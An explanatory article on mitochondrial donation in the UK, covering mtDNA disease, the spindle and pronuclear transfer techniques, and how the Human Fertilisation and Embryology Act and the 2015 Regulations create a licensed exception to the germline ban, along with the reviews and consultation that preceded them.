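# Mitochondrial donation in the UK: a licensed exception to the ban on germline change

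## Mitochondrial disease, the two donation techniques and the idea of a germline ban

Mitochondrial donation is a form of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in which an embryologist combines the nuclear DNA of the intended parents with the mitochondria of an egg donor. It lets women who would otherwise pass on a mitochondrial disease have a genetically related child with a much lower risk of the disease. In 2015 the United Kingdom became the first country to permit the treatment by law. British law otherwise bans fertility clinics from using eggs or embryos with altered DNA, and most countries have a similar rule, because such changes can pass to later generations. Parliament kept the ban but made a single exception, for mitochondrial donation. A regulator administers this exception clinic by clinic and patient by patient.

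### Mitochondria and their DNA

Mitochondria are tiny structures in the cytoplasm, the fluid that surrounds a cell's nucleus. They convert nutrients into the energy that cells need to move, divide and send signals, and an adult cell may hold a few hundred or several thousand of them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, reports in *Novel techniques for the prevention of mitochondrial DNA disorders* (2012) that mitochondria probably began as bacteria that settled inside other cells billions of years ago. Some of the bacterial genes later moved to the nucleus, while others stayed in a small, separate ring of DNA called mitochondrial DNA, or mtDNA, which copies itself independently of the chromosomes.

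Human mtDNA has 16,569 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) and 37 genes. Thirteen of the genes code for proteins that help produce energy, and the other 24 code for RNA molecules that the mitochondria need to build those proteins. The nucleus, which has some 20,000 genes, supplies nearly everything else. *Mitochondrial replacement approaches* (Klopstock, Klopstock and Prokisch, 2016) puts the number of mitochondrial proteins at more than 1,500. A mitochondrial disease can therefore start from a fault in either set of genes, but mitochondrial donation helps only when the fault is in the mtDNA.

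A child inherits nuclear DNA from both parents but mtDNA only from the mother. A mature egg contains 100,000 or more copies of mtDNA. A sperm also has mitochondria, which power its swimming. They enter the egg at fertilisation, but the egg soon breaks them down. For a long time that was the main explanation of maternal inheritance. More recent work, covered in the 2026 review *Sperm mitochondrial DNA copy number*, adds that the mitochondria of a mature sperm have usually lost their DNA before they reach the egg. Reports of fathers passing on mtDNA are rare and controversial. In practice, a man with an mtDNA disease does not pass it on, but his sister may pass it on to every child she has.

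### From mutation to disease

About one child in 5,000 is born with a disease of the mtDNA. These diseases mostly damage tissues that use a lot of energy, such as the brain, heart and muscles. They range from Leber hereditary optic neuropathy, which causes loss of sight in young adults, to Leigh syndrome, a degeneration of the nervous system that often kills in early childhood. There is no cure. In a 2025 statement by Newcastle Hospitals, the NHS trust whose clinic carries out mitochondrial donation, one mother described how her first son died at seven months. Tests then showed that she had mitochondrial disease. The diagnosis also accounted for two earlier deaths that nobody had properly explained, her brother's in his twenties and her maternal grandmother's in her forties.

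Because a cell has many copies of mtDNA, a mutation may be present in only some of them. A mixture of normal and mutant copies is called heteroplasmy, and having only one kind, whether normal or mutant, is called homoplasmy. The mutant load is the share of copies that are mutant. Tissues usually work normally until the load passes a threshold, which depends on the tissue and the mutation. Poulton, Chiaratti and colleagues (2010), in *Transmission of Mitochondrial DNA Diseases and Ways to Prevent Them*, put this threshold usually between 50 and 100%, but occasionally as low as 10%. They also estimate that one person in 400 carries a harmful mtDNA mutation. Far fewer people ever become seriously ill, in large part because of the threshold.

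The proportion of a person's mitochondrial DNA that is mutant predicts illness only roughly. Siblings with similar proportions can differ in how ill they become, and a few women with only mutant copies have no symptoms although their children are severely affected.

A stage in egg formation that geneticists call the bottleneck makes the disease hard to predict within a family. At this stage, the cells that will become a woman's eggs hold very few copies of mtDNA, which then multiply as the egg matures. Poulton and colleagues describe an increase from roughly 100 copies to about 100,000. In *Pathogenic mitochondrial DNA 3243A>G mutation*, a 2022 review of one common mutation, the corresponding figures are 30 to 35 copies and around 400,000.

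A narrower bottleneck makes a woman's eggs differ more from one another and from her, just as small samples from a mixed bag vary more than large ones. If 30% of her copies of mitochondrial DNA are mutant and each egg descends from 30 copies taken at random, the standard deviation of the mutant share across her eggs is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 30), or about 8 percentage points. If each egg descended from 300 copies, it would be under 3 points.

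### Two women, and what embryo testing can do for them

Embryo testing (PGT-M, for preimplantation genetic testing) relies on those differences. An embryologist takes a cell or two from each IVF embryo, usually on the third day, and measures the mutant load. The clinic then selects an embryo with a low load and transfers it to the womb without altering it.

Monnot, Gigarel and colleagues (2010), in *Segregation of mtDNA Throughout Human Embryofetal Development*, described a French patient whom it suited. She carried the mutation that causes MELAS, a syndrome of muscle disease and stroke-like episodes, at a load of 20% in her blood and 27% in the lining of her mouth. She had conceived naturally twice and ended both pregnancies after prenatal tests. One fetus had a load of about 75%, and the other had a load of roughly 40–60%, depending on the tissue.

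The researchers then analysed 35 of her embryos over three rounds of IVF. Six had no detectable mutation. In the others, the load ranged from 5% to 77%, with an average of 32%, close to her own. The standard deviation was 23 percentage points, nearly three times what a single draw of 30 copies would give. Monnot and colleagues found the pattern consistent with random drift and inferred that the bottleneck is tighter in some women than in others.

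Cells from the same embryo, however, had loads within 6 percentage points of each other. Without that agreement, a biopsy of one or two cells would reveal little about the rest. The doctors considered a load under 30% a hopeful sign and one over 60% a warning of serious disease, but they had no firm basis for predicting the effects of loads in between. They transferred two embryos with low loads. One child was born, with a load of about 5% in umbilical cord blood.

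One woman in the Newcastle programme had a mutation, m.4300A>G, that damages the heart muscle, and she had already lost an affected child. Tests found the mutation in all her mtDNA, within the limits of detection. The bottleneck makes no difference in her case, because every sample of her mtDNA carries only the mutated form. If she too had 35 embryos, a laboratory would report a load of 100% in each, and the clinic could not select one with a lower load.

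A woman with heteroplasmy but a very high load may be no better placed than the second woman. In *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*, Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues (2025) examined what remained of 67 fertilised eggs from ten such women after the nuclear DNA was removed for mitochondrial donation. Seven of the women had no egg with a load under 30%, and the other three had one each. In *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease*, McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues (2025) mention three women who tried embryo testing first and had no embryo fit to transfer. Newcastle therefore chooses between the two treatments according to how likely a woman is to produce an embryo with a load below 30%.

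Even where testing works, a daughter may inherit a small share of mutant mtDNA, and her own eggs will go through the bottleneck too. Women in either position can avoid passing on the disease altogether by using a donor's egg or adopting. Unlike these options, mitochondrial donation can give the second woman a child who is genetically hers, and the medical case for it depends on how much weight one gives to her wish for such a child.

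### Maternal spindle transfer and pronuclear transfer

Two techniques are legal in the UK. Both move the nuclear DNA from a cell with faulty mitochondria into one with healthy mitochondria. They differ mainly in whether this happens before or after fertilisation.

Maternal spindle transfer (MST) comes before it:

1. A doctor collects eggs from the intended mother and from a donor with healthy mtDNA.
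2. In a mature egg the chromosomes lie towards one side, on a structure called the spindle. An embryologist draws the spindle and its chromosomes out of the mother's egg and discards the rest of that egg, with nearly all of its mitochondria.
3. The embryologist removes the donor's spindle as well and discards it, but keeps the rest of the donor's egg.
4. The mother's spindle goes into the emptied donor egg.
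5. Only now does the embryologist fertilise the egg, with sperm from the intended father or a sperm donor. The embryo grows in the laboratory for some days before transfer to the womb.

Pronuclear transfer (PNT), the technique that Newcastle uses, follows fertilisation:

1. The embryologist fertilises the mother's eggs and the donor's eggs, normally with the same man's sperm. Newcastle usually freezes the mother's eggs beforehand and thaws them on the day that fresh donor eggs become available.
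2. Each fertilised egg soon contains two pronuclei, small membrane-bound packets that hold the chromosomes of the egg and of the sperm before the two sets come together. Newcastle carries out the transfer at this stage, 8 to 13 hours after injecting the sperm.
3. The embryologist takes both pronuclei out of the donor's fertilised egg and discards them.
4. The two pronuclei of the intended parents come out of the mother's fertilised egg, and the embryologist discards what is left of it.
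5. The parents' pronuclei go under the outer coat of the emptied donor egg, where a fusion agent made from the envelope of a virus merges them with it. The embryo then grows for five or six days.

Both methods had long been used in animals. Researchers were moving pronuclei between mouse eggs in the early 1980s, and in 2009 a team in Oregon reported three healthy macaques born after MST.

Neither technique is plainly better. PNT takes apart two fertilised eggs to make one embryo, which is a serious objection for anyone who thinks that a human embryo has moral standing from fertilisation, whereas MST takes apart only unfertilised eggs. *Current state of the art in the transmission of mitochondrial DNA pathogenic variants* (Reguera-Cabezas, Martínez-Pastor and Soriano-Úbeda, 2026) describes a technical risk of MST. The chromosomes on a spindle have no membrane to protect them, as those in pronuclei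 do, so rough handling can lose some of them. Hyslop and colleagues see a possible advantage in MST for some patients. Fewer of their PNT patients' eggs fertilised normally, perhaps partly because of the mutation, and with MST fertilisation would take place in an egg with healthy mitochondria.

Both techniques transfer a little of the mother's mtDNA along with her nuclear DNA, which is called carryover. Mitochondria cluster around the nuclear DNA, so the embryologist cannot remove a spindle or a pronucleus without some of the surrounding cytoplasm. Klopstock and colleagues describe a few thousand of the mother's copies entering an egg that holds several hundred thousand of the donor's. For example, 3,000 copies among 300,000 would be about 1%. If the mother is homoplasmic for the mutation, every copy carried over is mutant.

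An embryologist can reduce carryover by transferring less cytoplasm, but the share of the mother's mtDNA can still rise later, because it sometimes multiplies faster than the donor's or collects in the cells that form the body. The Newcastle team therefore describes mitochondrial donation as reducing the risk of disease rather than preventing it.

### Germline change and the germline ban

Most medical treatment, including the repair of a gene in blood or muscle, affects only the patient. A germline change alters eggs, sperm or embryos in a way that later generations can inherit. A germline ban is a law or convention that forbids making such changes in human reproduction. Klopstock and colleagues attribute these bans to worries about safety, ethics and the effects on society. A mistake in the germline could affect generations of people who had no say in the matter.

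Unlike embryo testing, which leaves the embryo's DNA unchanged, mitochondrial donation raises the problem because children inherit mtDNA from their mothers. A girl born after MST or PNT has the donor's mtDNA in her eggs, along with any of her mother's mtDNA left by carryover. She can pass both to her children, and through her daughters to their children. A boy also has the donor's mtDNA in his cells, but he does not pass it to his children.

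In the late 1990s, an American clinic injected cytoplasm from donors' eggs into the eggs of women who had trouble conceiving. Two of fifteen children still had detectable donor mitochondria at one year of age. The researchers announced "the first case of human germline genetic modification resulting in normal healthy children", according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics.

Mitochondrial donation could avoid any germline ban if clinics used it to make only boys, as an expert committee of the US National Academies of Sciences recommended. But patients would have fewer embryos to use, because clinics would have to determine each embryo's sex and set aside about half. A single PNT procedure in Newcastle has produced at most seven intact embryos, and sometimes none.

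Others deny that the problem exists. They argue that the procedure is more like an organ transplant than a genetic modification, because the embryologist exchanges whole mitochondria without editing any DNA. The Nuffield Council's working group disagreed and classed mitochondrial donation as a germline therapy, but thought it would be ethical to offer once the evidence on safety and effectiveness was good enough. Both sides agree on the biology but disagree about whether a germline change has to alter a DNA sequence, or whether changing which DNA the descendants receive is enough.

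The UK kept its ban on germline change but made a licensed exception for mitochondrial donation. In 2008, Parliament amended the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 so that later regulations could allow treatment to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations, which a minister signed on 4 March 2015, did so (Craven, Herbert and colleagues, 2015, *Research into Policy*). A clinic may offer MST or PNT only under a licence from the fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which must also approve each patient.

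## The statutory ban and the 2015 Regulations

British law bans germline change by controlling what fertility clinics may put into a woman's body. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 ("the Act"), which Parliament amended heavily in 2008, clinics may use only "permitted" eggs, sperm and embryos, and those with altered DNA do not normally qualify. The Department of Health's *Mitochondrial Donation* (2014), a consultation paper on the draft 2015 Regulations, presents this as a key principle of the Act, with "just one exception".

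### Permitted eggs and embryos

Section 3(2) of the Act forbids anyone to place in a woman an embryo that is not a permitted embryo, or eggs or sperm that are not permitted. Section 3ZA, in force since October 2009, defines the terms:

- A permitted egg comes from a woman's ovaries, and its nuclear and mitochondrial DNA are unaltered.
- Permitted sperm come from a man's testes, and their DNA is likewise unaltered.
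- A permitted embryo results from the fertilisation of a permitted egg by permitted sperm. Nobody has altered the DNA of any of its cells, and every cell in it comes from the division of its own cells.

These definitions exclude much besides gene editing. They rule out cloned embryos, because no sperm fertilised an egg to make them, and eggs grown from stem cells in a laboratory, because they did not come from anyone's ovaries.

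The definitions also apply whether or not later generations could inherit the change. The American proposal to use mitochondrial donation only for sons would not avoid section 3(2), because the clinic would still place an embryo with altered mtDNA in a woman.

Some of the Act's other prohibitions allow exceptions under licence. Creating an embryo outside the body, for instance, is unlawful "except in pursuance of a licence", so every IVF clinic needs one. Section 3(2) contains no such exception, so the HFEA cannot waive it for a clinic.

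A second rule applies earlier, in the laboratory. Schedule 2 to the Act lists the activities a licence may cover. Paragraph 1(4) prevents a treatment licence from covering any change to the DNA in an embryo's cells, whether nuclear or mitochondrial, unless the purpose is to make an embryo that regulations permit. Outside that exception, a clinic may not make an altered embryo for treatment, and section 3(2) stops it from transferring one that somebody else has made. An older version of paragraph 1(4) referred to a cell's "genetic structure", a phrase the HFEA had to interpret in 2005.

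Paragraph 1(4) does not apply to research, and the paragraphs on research licences contain no ban on altering DNA. The HFEA can license a project that creates and uses human embryos if the project needs them and serves a listed purpose, such as developing treatments for serious disease. Researchers must stop using each embryo within 14 days of its creation, not counting time in storage, and section 3(2) bans transferring it to a woman. Scientists could therefore study PNT in human embryos, under licence, before Parliament allowed it as a treatment.

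### The offence

Breaking section 3(2) is a crime under section 41 of the Act, punishable by up to ten years in prison, a fine or both. Creating, keeping or using an embryo without the necessary licence is a lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of two years. An embryologist at an IVF clinic who edited an embryo and then threw it away would probably face the lesser charge, for using an embryo outside the terms of the clinic's licence. A doctor who transferred the edited embryo to a patient would risk the ten-year sentence.

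People working under a licence have a defence if they took all reasonable steps and exercised due diligence to avoid the offence. Staff also have a defence if they followed the directions of someone they reasonably believed to be acting under a licence. This second defence covers only acts that a licence could have made lawful, so it does not help a person charged under section 3(2). In England and Wales, prosecutions under the Act require the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, and Northern Ireland has an equivalent rule.

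### The power to make an exception

The exception begins in section 3ZA(5) of the Act, which Parliament added in 2008 along with the definitions. It lets regulations treat an egg or embryo as permitted even though it has gone through "a prescribed process designed to prevent the transmission of serious mitochondrial disease", provided this happens in "prescribed circumstances". "Prescribed" means set out in regulations, which the Secretary of State makes after both Houses of Parliament have approved a draft.

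In 2008 Parliament fixed the purpose and left the process and the circumstances to be decided later. The government at the time gave no timetable but, according to the Department of Health, promised to use the power only once the techniques were considered safe and effective. Section 3ZA(5) does not include that promise or any other test of safety.

The power is wider in one respect than it is usually described. The HFEA expert panel's *Third scientific review* (2014) describes a power to prevent mitochondrial disease "due to mutations in mtDNA", but section 3ZA(5) refers only to "serious mitochondrial disease", and faults in nuclear genes cause many such diseases. Read literally, the subsection might allow regulations permitting the repair of a nuclear gene in an embryo if the fault in that gene caused a mitochondrial disease. A court might well reject that reading as far from what Parliament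 intended. The 2015 Regulations avoid the question because they cover only abnormalities caused by mitochondrial DNA.

PNT needed the exception in paragraph 1(4) of Schedule 2 as well as section 3ZA(5). The Act counts an egg in the process of fertilisation as an embryo, so PNT takes place between two embryos. Regulations under section 3ZA(5) could make the resulting embryo lawful to transfer, but without the exception no clinic could have held a licence to create it. Paragraph 1(4) lets a licence authorise altering an embryo to create one that those regulations will permit. MST does not need this exception because the embryologist works on eggs before fertilisation, and paragraph 1(4) concerns only embryos.

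The pronuclei that an embryologist moves in PNT have not yet formed a single nucleus. Another 2008 amendment, to section 2 of the Act, defines an embryo's "nuclear DNA" to include DNA in the pronucleus, making clear that rules about nuclear DNA apply at this stage.

### Regulations 3 to 9

In March 2013 the HFEA advised the government to keep any exception narrow. According to the Department of Health, the HFEA found general support for the treatment, provided it was safe enough and strictly controlled, and recommended that the regulator approve its use case by case.

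The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015 ("the Regulations") came into force on 29 October 2015. They never use the names MST and PNT. They set out one route for eggs and another for embryos, with nearly identical conditions:

| Condition | Eggs (MST) | Embryos (PNT) |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary permitted eggs or embryos, from the eggs of different women | Regulation 3(a) | Regulation 6(a) |
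| Transfer of all the nuclear DNA | Regulation 4 | Regulation 7 |
| An HFEA determination naming the woman at risk | Regulation 5 | Regulation 8 |
| No alteration afterwards | Regulation 3(c) | Regulation 6(c) |
| Express provision in the clinic's licence | Regulation 9(1) | Regulation 9(2) |

The two eggs or embryos used in mitochondrial donation must meet the ordinary definitions in section 3ZA. An egg or embryo permitted only because of the Regulations does not qualify, so a clinic cannot use the product of one donation in another. If a clinic uses embryos, the eggs they were created from must come from different women, but the sperm need not come from the same man.

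None of these conditions requires the donor to have healthy mitochondria, and the legal tests of risk concern only the intended mother. The explanatory note describes the donor's egg or embryo as healthy, but the note is not part of the law. The law leaves checking the donor to the clinic and the HFEA, although a process that used a donor with the same disease as the mother could hardly count as "designed to prevent" it.

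#### Moving all the nuclear DNA

The embryologist first removes all the nuclear DNA from the donor's egg or embryo and from the intended mother's. The embryologist then puts all the nuclear DNA from the intended mother's egg or embryo into the donor's. If embryos are used, this includes the DNA from the sperm.

The word "all" rules out any mixture of the two women's chromosomes. It also means that an embryologist who lost one of the mother's chromosomes during MST, a risk Reguera-Cabezas and colleagues describe, would not have carried out the process in regulation 4.

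The Regulations make an allowance for polar bodies, the tiny cells that an egg sheds with its surplus chromosomes. These often remain beside the egg under its outer coat. The embryologist may leave a polar body's DNA where it is, remove it, or destroy it in place. That DNA does not count towards what must go into the donor's egg.

The Regulations also allow for carryover of the mother's mitochondria. Under regulation 2, removing or inserting nuclear DNA includes any material that "necessarily" goes with it, which may include "associated organelles", a term that covers mitochondria. Without this allowance, a critic could have argued that every transfer went beyond the legal process, because each one carries over some of the mother's mitochondria. The Regulations set no maximum for carryover, but an embryologist who deliberately moved more cytoplasm than the technique required would have difficulty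 describing the surplus as necessary.

#### No other alteration

Once the process is complete, nobody may alter the nuclear or mitochondrial DNA of the resulting egg. The same applies to every cell of an embryo made by pronuclear transfer (PNT), and nobody may add cells to the embryo. These restrictions do not cover removing a cell for testing.

An embryo created from an MST egg is also a permitted embryo, but under the ordinary definition in section 3ZA(4). The egg is now a permitted egg, so fertilising it with permitted sperm meets that definition, provided that the embryo's DNA is not altered and no cells are added.

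#### A named woman

The Regulations next require the HFEA to make a formal decision, called a determination, about one named woman. It must find that there is a particular risk that her eggs, or embryos made from them, have mitochondrial abnormalities caused by mtDNA. It must also find that a person with those abnormalities would be at significant risk of serious mitochondrial disease. The HFEA's Statutory Approvals Committee applies both tests.

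The second test was wider in the draft of February 2014. As the Department of Health set it out, that version required a significant risk of a serious disability, serious illness or other serious medical condition, which is almost the same wording the Act uses for embryo testing. The final Regulations replaced this wording with "serious mitochondrial disease", the phrase in section 3ZA(5), which tied each approval more closely to the purpose Parliament had set.

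The determination must concern the woman who supplies the nuclear DNA, so a clinic cannot use one patient's approval for her sister, even if both carry the same mutation. The determination probably also has to come before the process, because an egg or embryo qualifies only if the process took place in circumstances where the HFEA "has issued" it.

#### The clinic's licence

Under regulation 9, a reference to permitted eggs or embryos in any licence, old or new, excludes those made by mitochondrial donation unless the licence expressly includes them. A treatment licence can authorise a clinic to place "any permitted embryo" in a woman, and the Regulations added a new kind of permitted embryo. Without regulation 9, ordinary IVF clinics could have claimed that their existing licences allowed them to offer mitochondrial donation from 29 October 2015.

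A clinic that ignored this requirement would probably commit the lesser offence of using an embryo without the necessary licence. If it had used the right process for an approved woman, the embryo would still be a permitted embryo, so transferring it would not break section 3(2).

The remaining regulations mostly deal with the donor's legal position and with information about her. They also prevent anyone from withdrawing consent to the use of an egg or embryo in the process once the intended mother's nuclear DNA is inside the donor's egg or embryo. The Regulations do not require anyone to monitor the children's health, because the Department of Health considered monitoring vital but outside the scope of the power to make them.

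### Why the HFEA cannot approve a new technique

Regulations 4 and 7, rather than the HFEA, determine which techniques count as mitochondrial donation. The HFEA decides whether a clinic may offer it and whether a particular woman qualifies.

The 2015 Regulations would not permit a method that moved the chromosomes of a polar body into the donor's egg and left the mother's main set behind, even if there were good evidence that it was safer. The idea is reasonable, because a polar body also contains the mother's chromosomes and has few mitochondria. But regulation 4 requires the transfer of all the nuclear DNA that is *not* in a polar body. The new egg would therefore not meet regulation 3, and using it in treatment would be a crime under section 3(2). A new technique that worked on embryos would also be subject to paragraph 1(4) of Schedule 2, under which the HFEA can license an alteration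 only if the result will be an embryo that regulations permit.

The Department of Health intended this, and said in its consultation paper that the draft regulations would not cover any technique developed later. A new technique would need new regulations and the approval of Parliament. The main benefit is that neither the regulator nor a clinic can widen the exception by interpretation. But a better technique must wait for a minister to find time for it and for both Houses to vote, even if it serves the same patients and the same purpose.

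Section 3ZA(5) allows new regulations to add a technique for preventing serious mitochondrial disease. New regulations could not extend to treating infertility or editing a gene for cystic fibrosis unless Parliament amended the Act itself.

### Six cases

For the Newcastle patient whose mtDNA all appeared to carry the mutation m.4300A>G, the HFEA issues a determination in her name, and a clinic with the right licence carries out PNT by moving the pronuclei from her fertilised egg into a donor's. The resulting embryo does not meet the ordinary definition of a permitted embryo in section 3ZA(4), because its mtDNA has changed, but regulation 6 makes it one. The exception in paragraph 1(4) of Schedule 2 allows the clinic to create the embryo. The clinic may transfer it because the clinic's licence expressly covers such embryos, as regulation 9(2) requires.

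*PNT for age-related infertility.* A woman of 43 has had several failed rounds of IVF, and her doctor thinks that a younger woman's egg cytoplasm might help. The embryologist would do the same work as in the first case, but Regulation 8 rules it out because the HFEA could not make the necessary determination. Even if the doctor argued that ageing had damaged the mtDNA in her eggs, the HFEA would still have to find a significant risk that a person with that damage would have serious mitochondrial disease, which is a different problem from difficulty conceiving. The laboratory work would also be unlawful, because its purpose would not be to create an embryo that the Regulations permit. A minister could not allow the treatment through new regulations, because section 3ZA(5) is limited to mitochondrial disease.

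If an approved woman also carries a harmful mutation in a nuclear gene and the clinic corrects it in the embryo after PNT, the embryo is no longer a permitted embryo under regulation 6(c)(i). Editing the embryo before PNT would exclude it under regulation 6(a)(i), which requires both embryos used in PNT to be unaltered at the start.

The same rule would probably also prohibit adding an editing enzyme to destroy the mutant mtDNA left by carryover. Although this would be meant to make the donation work better, it would still change the mitochondrial DNA of the embryo's cells after the process. New regulations could perhaps allow it, because it aims to prevent mitochondrial disease, but they could not allow the correction of a nuclear gene for an unrelated condition.

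In the late 1990s, the American clinic injected a donor's cytoplasm, including its mitochondria, into its patients' eggs and left the patients' nuclear DNA in place. Regulation 4 excludes this method, even for a woman the HFEA has approved for MST, because the regulation requires the embryologist to remove all the nuclear DNA from both eggs and put the mother's into the donor's egg.

A clinic might reply that it did not need the Regulations because adding mitochondria leaves the egg's own mtDNA unchanged, so the egg is still "unaltered" and meets the ordinary definition in section 3ZA(2). The Act does not define "altered", so this reading is possible. But MST and PNT do not change the sequence of any mtDNA either, and the Department of Health took the view in 2014 that the Act made both unlawful until regulations allowed them. On that view, adding a second woman's mtDNA to an egg would also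 alter it.

A clinic might want to repeat the process on an egg already made by it, to reduce carryover of the mother's mtDNA. For example, the first transfer might leave her share at about 1%, or 3,000 copies among 300,000. The embryologist would then move the spindle again, into an egg from a second donor, along with another 3,000 copies from around it. If the mitochondria had mixed evenly in the first donor's egg, only about 30 of those copies would be the mother's, and her share would fall to about 0.01%. In practice it would probably fall by less, since her mitochondria start out clustered around her chromosomes.

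Regulation 3(a)(i) forbids a second transfer on an egg produced by a first, whatever its medical merits, because that egg is permitted only under the Regulations. Regulation 6(a)(ii) forbids a clinic from carrying out MST, fertilising the egg and then using the embryo for PNT. New regulations could remove either restriction.

If a woman born from mitochondrial donation later conceives naturally, neither she nor her doctor needs permission from the HFEA, although her children will inherit the donor's mtDNA. Under section 1(2) and (3) of the Act, the rules on creating, keeping and using embryos apply only outside the human body. Section 3(2) does not apply either, because nobody has placed an embryo in her.

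If she needed IVF instead, a clinic would have to know whether her eggs were permitted. They would have come from her ovaries, but their mtDNA would descend from a deliberate change made a generation earlier. The better reading is that nobody has altered the DNA of these eggs, because they inherited it. Otherwise the Act would bar her from ordinary fertility treatment with her own eggs because of how her parents conceived her. On the same reading, she could have mitochondrial donation herself if her mother's mutation had returned to a high level in her eggs, though the HFEA would have to make a new determination for her. Regulation 3(a)(i) would not prevent this, because it excludes eggs that have been through the process, not the eggs of a person born from it.

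## Scientific reviews, public consultation and the votes in Parliament

In 2008 Parliament created the power to make an exception, but no minister used it until 2015. Legally, a minister needed only to draft regulations and win the approval of both Houses. The government chose to add three scientific reviews, a public dialogue and a consultation on the draft. None of these could legally block the regulations. But ministers had promised in 2008 to wait until the techniques were considered safe and effective, so an unfavourable scientific review would probably have stopped the regulations.

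Researchers at Newcastle University, who had held an HFEA licence to study PNT in human embryos since September 2005, began the process in November 2010 by asking the Department of Health to start work on regulations. The Act did not oblige the government to respond, but in February 2011 the Health Secretary asked the HFEA for expert views on whether the techniques were safe and effective, according to Craven and colleagues of the Newcastle team.

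### The expert panel's three reviews

The HFEA set up a small panel of scientists and clinicians, which reported in April 2011. Its evidence included the healthy macaques born in Oregon after MST, and a 2010 paper in which the Newcastle team showed that PNT was feasible in human embryos. The panel thought that both techniques could help women who had no other way to have a healthy child of their own. It found nothing to suggest that they were unsafe, but warned that there were few data. It therefore named three experiments as critical and advised that researchers complete them before anyone considered the techniques safe and effective for patients. The panel revised its view of these experiments in 2013 and 2014:

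| Experiment | 2011 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MST in human eggs, followed by fertilisation | Critical | Done once; follow-up still critical | Follow-up still critical |
| PNT in normally fertilised human eggs, compared with ordinary IVF | Critical | Under way; still critical | Results due soon; still critical |
| PNT in monkeys, with normal offspring | Critical | No longer required | No longer required |

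By the time of the HFEA's *Scientific review of the safety and efficacy of methods to avoid mitochondrial disease* (2013), the panel had results from human eggs. One team had carried out MST on 65 donated eggs and kept another 33 as controls. Fertilisation was abnormal in 53% of cases, as shown by an irregular number of pronuclei. The remaining embryos reached the blastocyst stage, at five or six days, about as often as the controls. The researchers grew five stem cell lines from embryos that seemed to have fertilised normally, and all five had normal chromosomes and only the donor's mtDNA.

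A second team moved spindles between eggs and then activated the eggs, prompting them to develop without sperm. Carryover started below 1%, fell until the team could no longer detect it, and was still undetectable after more than a year of growing the cells in the laboratory. The Newcastle researchers also showed the panel unpublished results for PNT in normally fertilised eggs. Once they had improved the timing of each step, a significant proportion of the embryos became blastocysts.

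The panel called this good progress but asked for more work on the efficiency of MST and wanted to see the finished PNT results. It also added a critical experiment, comparing individual cells from the same embryo to find out whether they held different mixtures of mtDNA.

At the same time, the panel dropped the monkey experiment. Unpublished work indicated that fertilised macaque eggs did not survive PNT well, and the panel had come to doubt that macaques were a good enough model for humans. It also thought that experimenting on primates was unethical when the results were unlikely to be informative. Lord Alton, an independent peer who opposed the Regulations, attacked this reasoning in a 2015 speech reprinted in his *Extracts from the debate on the motion moved by Lord Deben*. He argued that if macaque embryos fared badly and human eggs were even more sensitive, the panel should have become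 more cautious.

The evidence on sensitivity was mixed. Human eggs were more prone to abnormal fertilisation after MST, while macaque eggs seemed more sensitive to freezing. The panel had a reasonable case for dropping the test, but doing so left a gap in the evidence. The healthy monkeys had all come from MST, whereas the Newcastle team used PNT, for which the live-birth evidence came mainly from mice.

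For its third review, in June 2014, the panel considered 17 submissions and many new publications. It met three times, once in a workshop with some of the researchers. The HFEA published its conclusion that scientists were "well on the way" to answering the earlier questions, but that some experiments still had to be finished before any clinic offered treatment. The panel could not yet say whether MST or PNT was better. As a precaution, it suggested that clinics consider choosing donors with the same mtDNA haplogroup, or broad family, as the mother.

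In all three reviews, the panel found that the evidence did not suggest the techniques were unsafe. This is weaker than finding that they were safe, and its value depends on how closely researchers had looked for harm. Hardly anyone had looked closely by 2011, but by 2014 several groups had tested human eggs and embryos without finding a reason to stop, so the same finding gave more reassurance. The panel defended its wording by saying that research can reduce the risk of a first use in patients but can never guarantee the result.

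### The Nuffield inquiry and the public dialogue

The panel's remit excluded ethics, which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics examined in a separate six-month inquiry. A working group of six, led by the science writer Geoff Watts, issued an open call for evidence and heard from 12 invited speakers, including scientists, philosophers and social scientists. Its report, published in June 2012, made approval conditional on proper information and support for families, as well as good evidence of safety and effectiveness.

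The Council approved the techniques on the condition that clinics at first offer them only in a research trial at specialist centres, and only to parents who agreed to follow-up. Ministers planned instead to have the HFEA license them as treatment. Supporters who cited the Council in Parliament were therefore citing its approval of a more cautious scheme than the government's.

The inquiry had some links with Newcastle, although Craven and colleagues describe it as independent. The Wellcome Trust, one of the Council's three funders, announced £4.4 million for a mitochondrial research centre there in January 2012. A co-author of the Newcastle history was also a member of the Council, though not of the working group. These links do not discredit the working group's published reasoning, but they are a reason to judge the report by its arguments rather than by its description as independent.

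Also in January 2012, two Secretaries of State asked the HFEA to find out what the public thought of mitochondrial donation. The HFEA worked with Sciencewise, a national centre for public dialogue on science policy. It first held workshops, where members of the public discussed the subject at length, and surveyed a representative sample. From September to December it added an open questionnaire, open meetings and a focus group of patients.

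A representative survey can show what the public thinks on first hearing of a technique, and workshops can show how views change with more information. An open questionnaire mostly reaches people who already feel strongly. Campaigners understood this, and one briefing, hosted by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of human genetic modification, called it "imperative that there is a strong response" before the questionnaire closed.

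The "general support" that the HFEA reported in March 2013 was conditional on safety and regulation, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Draft regulations on mitochondrial replacement techniques echo Council recommendations*. People's main worries were safety, the role of the donor and how the regulator would control the treatment. Watermeyer and Rowe (2013) assessed the consultation for its organisers in *Evaluation of the project*, and Craven and colleagues report that it was praised as a model of public engagement. People who support a treatment provided that it is safe enough have not yet agreed to it, so ministers had public support for going ahead only if the scientists were satisfied.

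### The 2014 consultation

The government announced in June 2013 that it would draft regulations, and it consulted on the draft from 27 February to 21 May 2014. It received 1,857 responses. Fiona Bruce, a Conservative MP who opposed the treatment, later told the Commons that 1,152 of them (62%) were against introducing the techniques, according to the debate transcript republished by Parallel Parliament (2015). The rest were in favour or took no side. The government had asked for comments on the detail of the draft, but four in five respondents said only whether they supported or opposed the techniques in principle.

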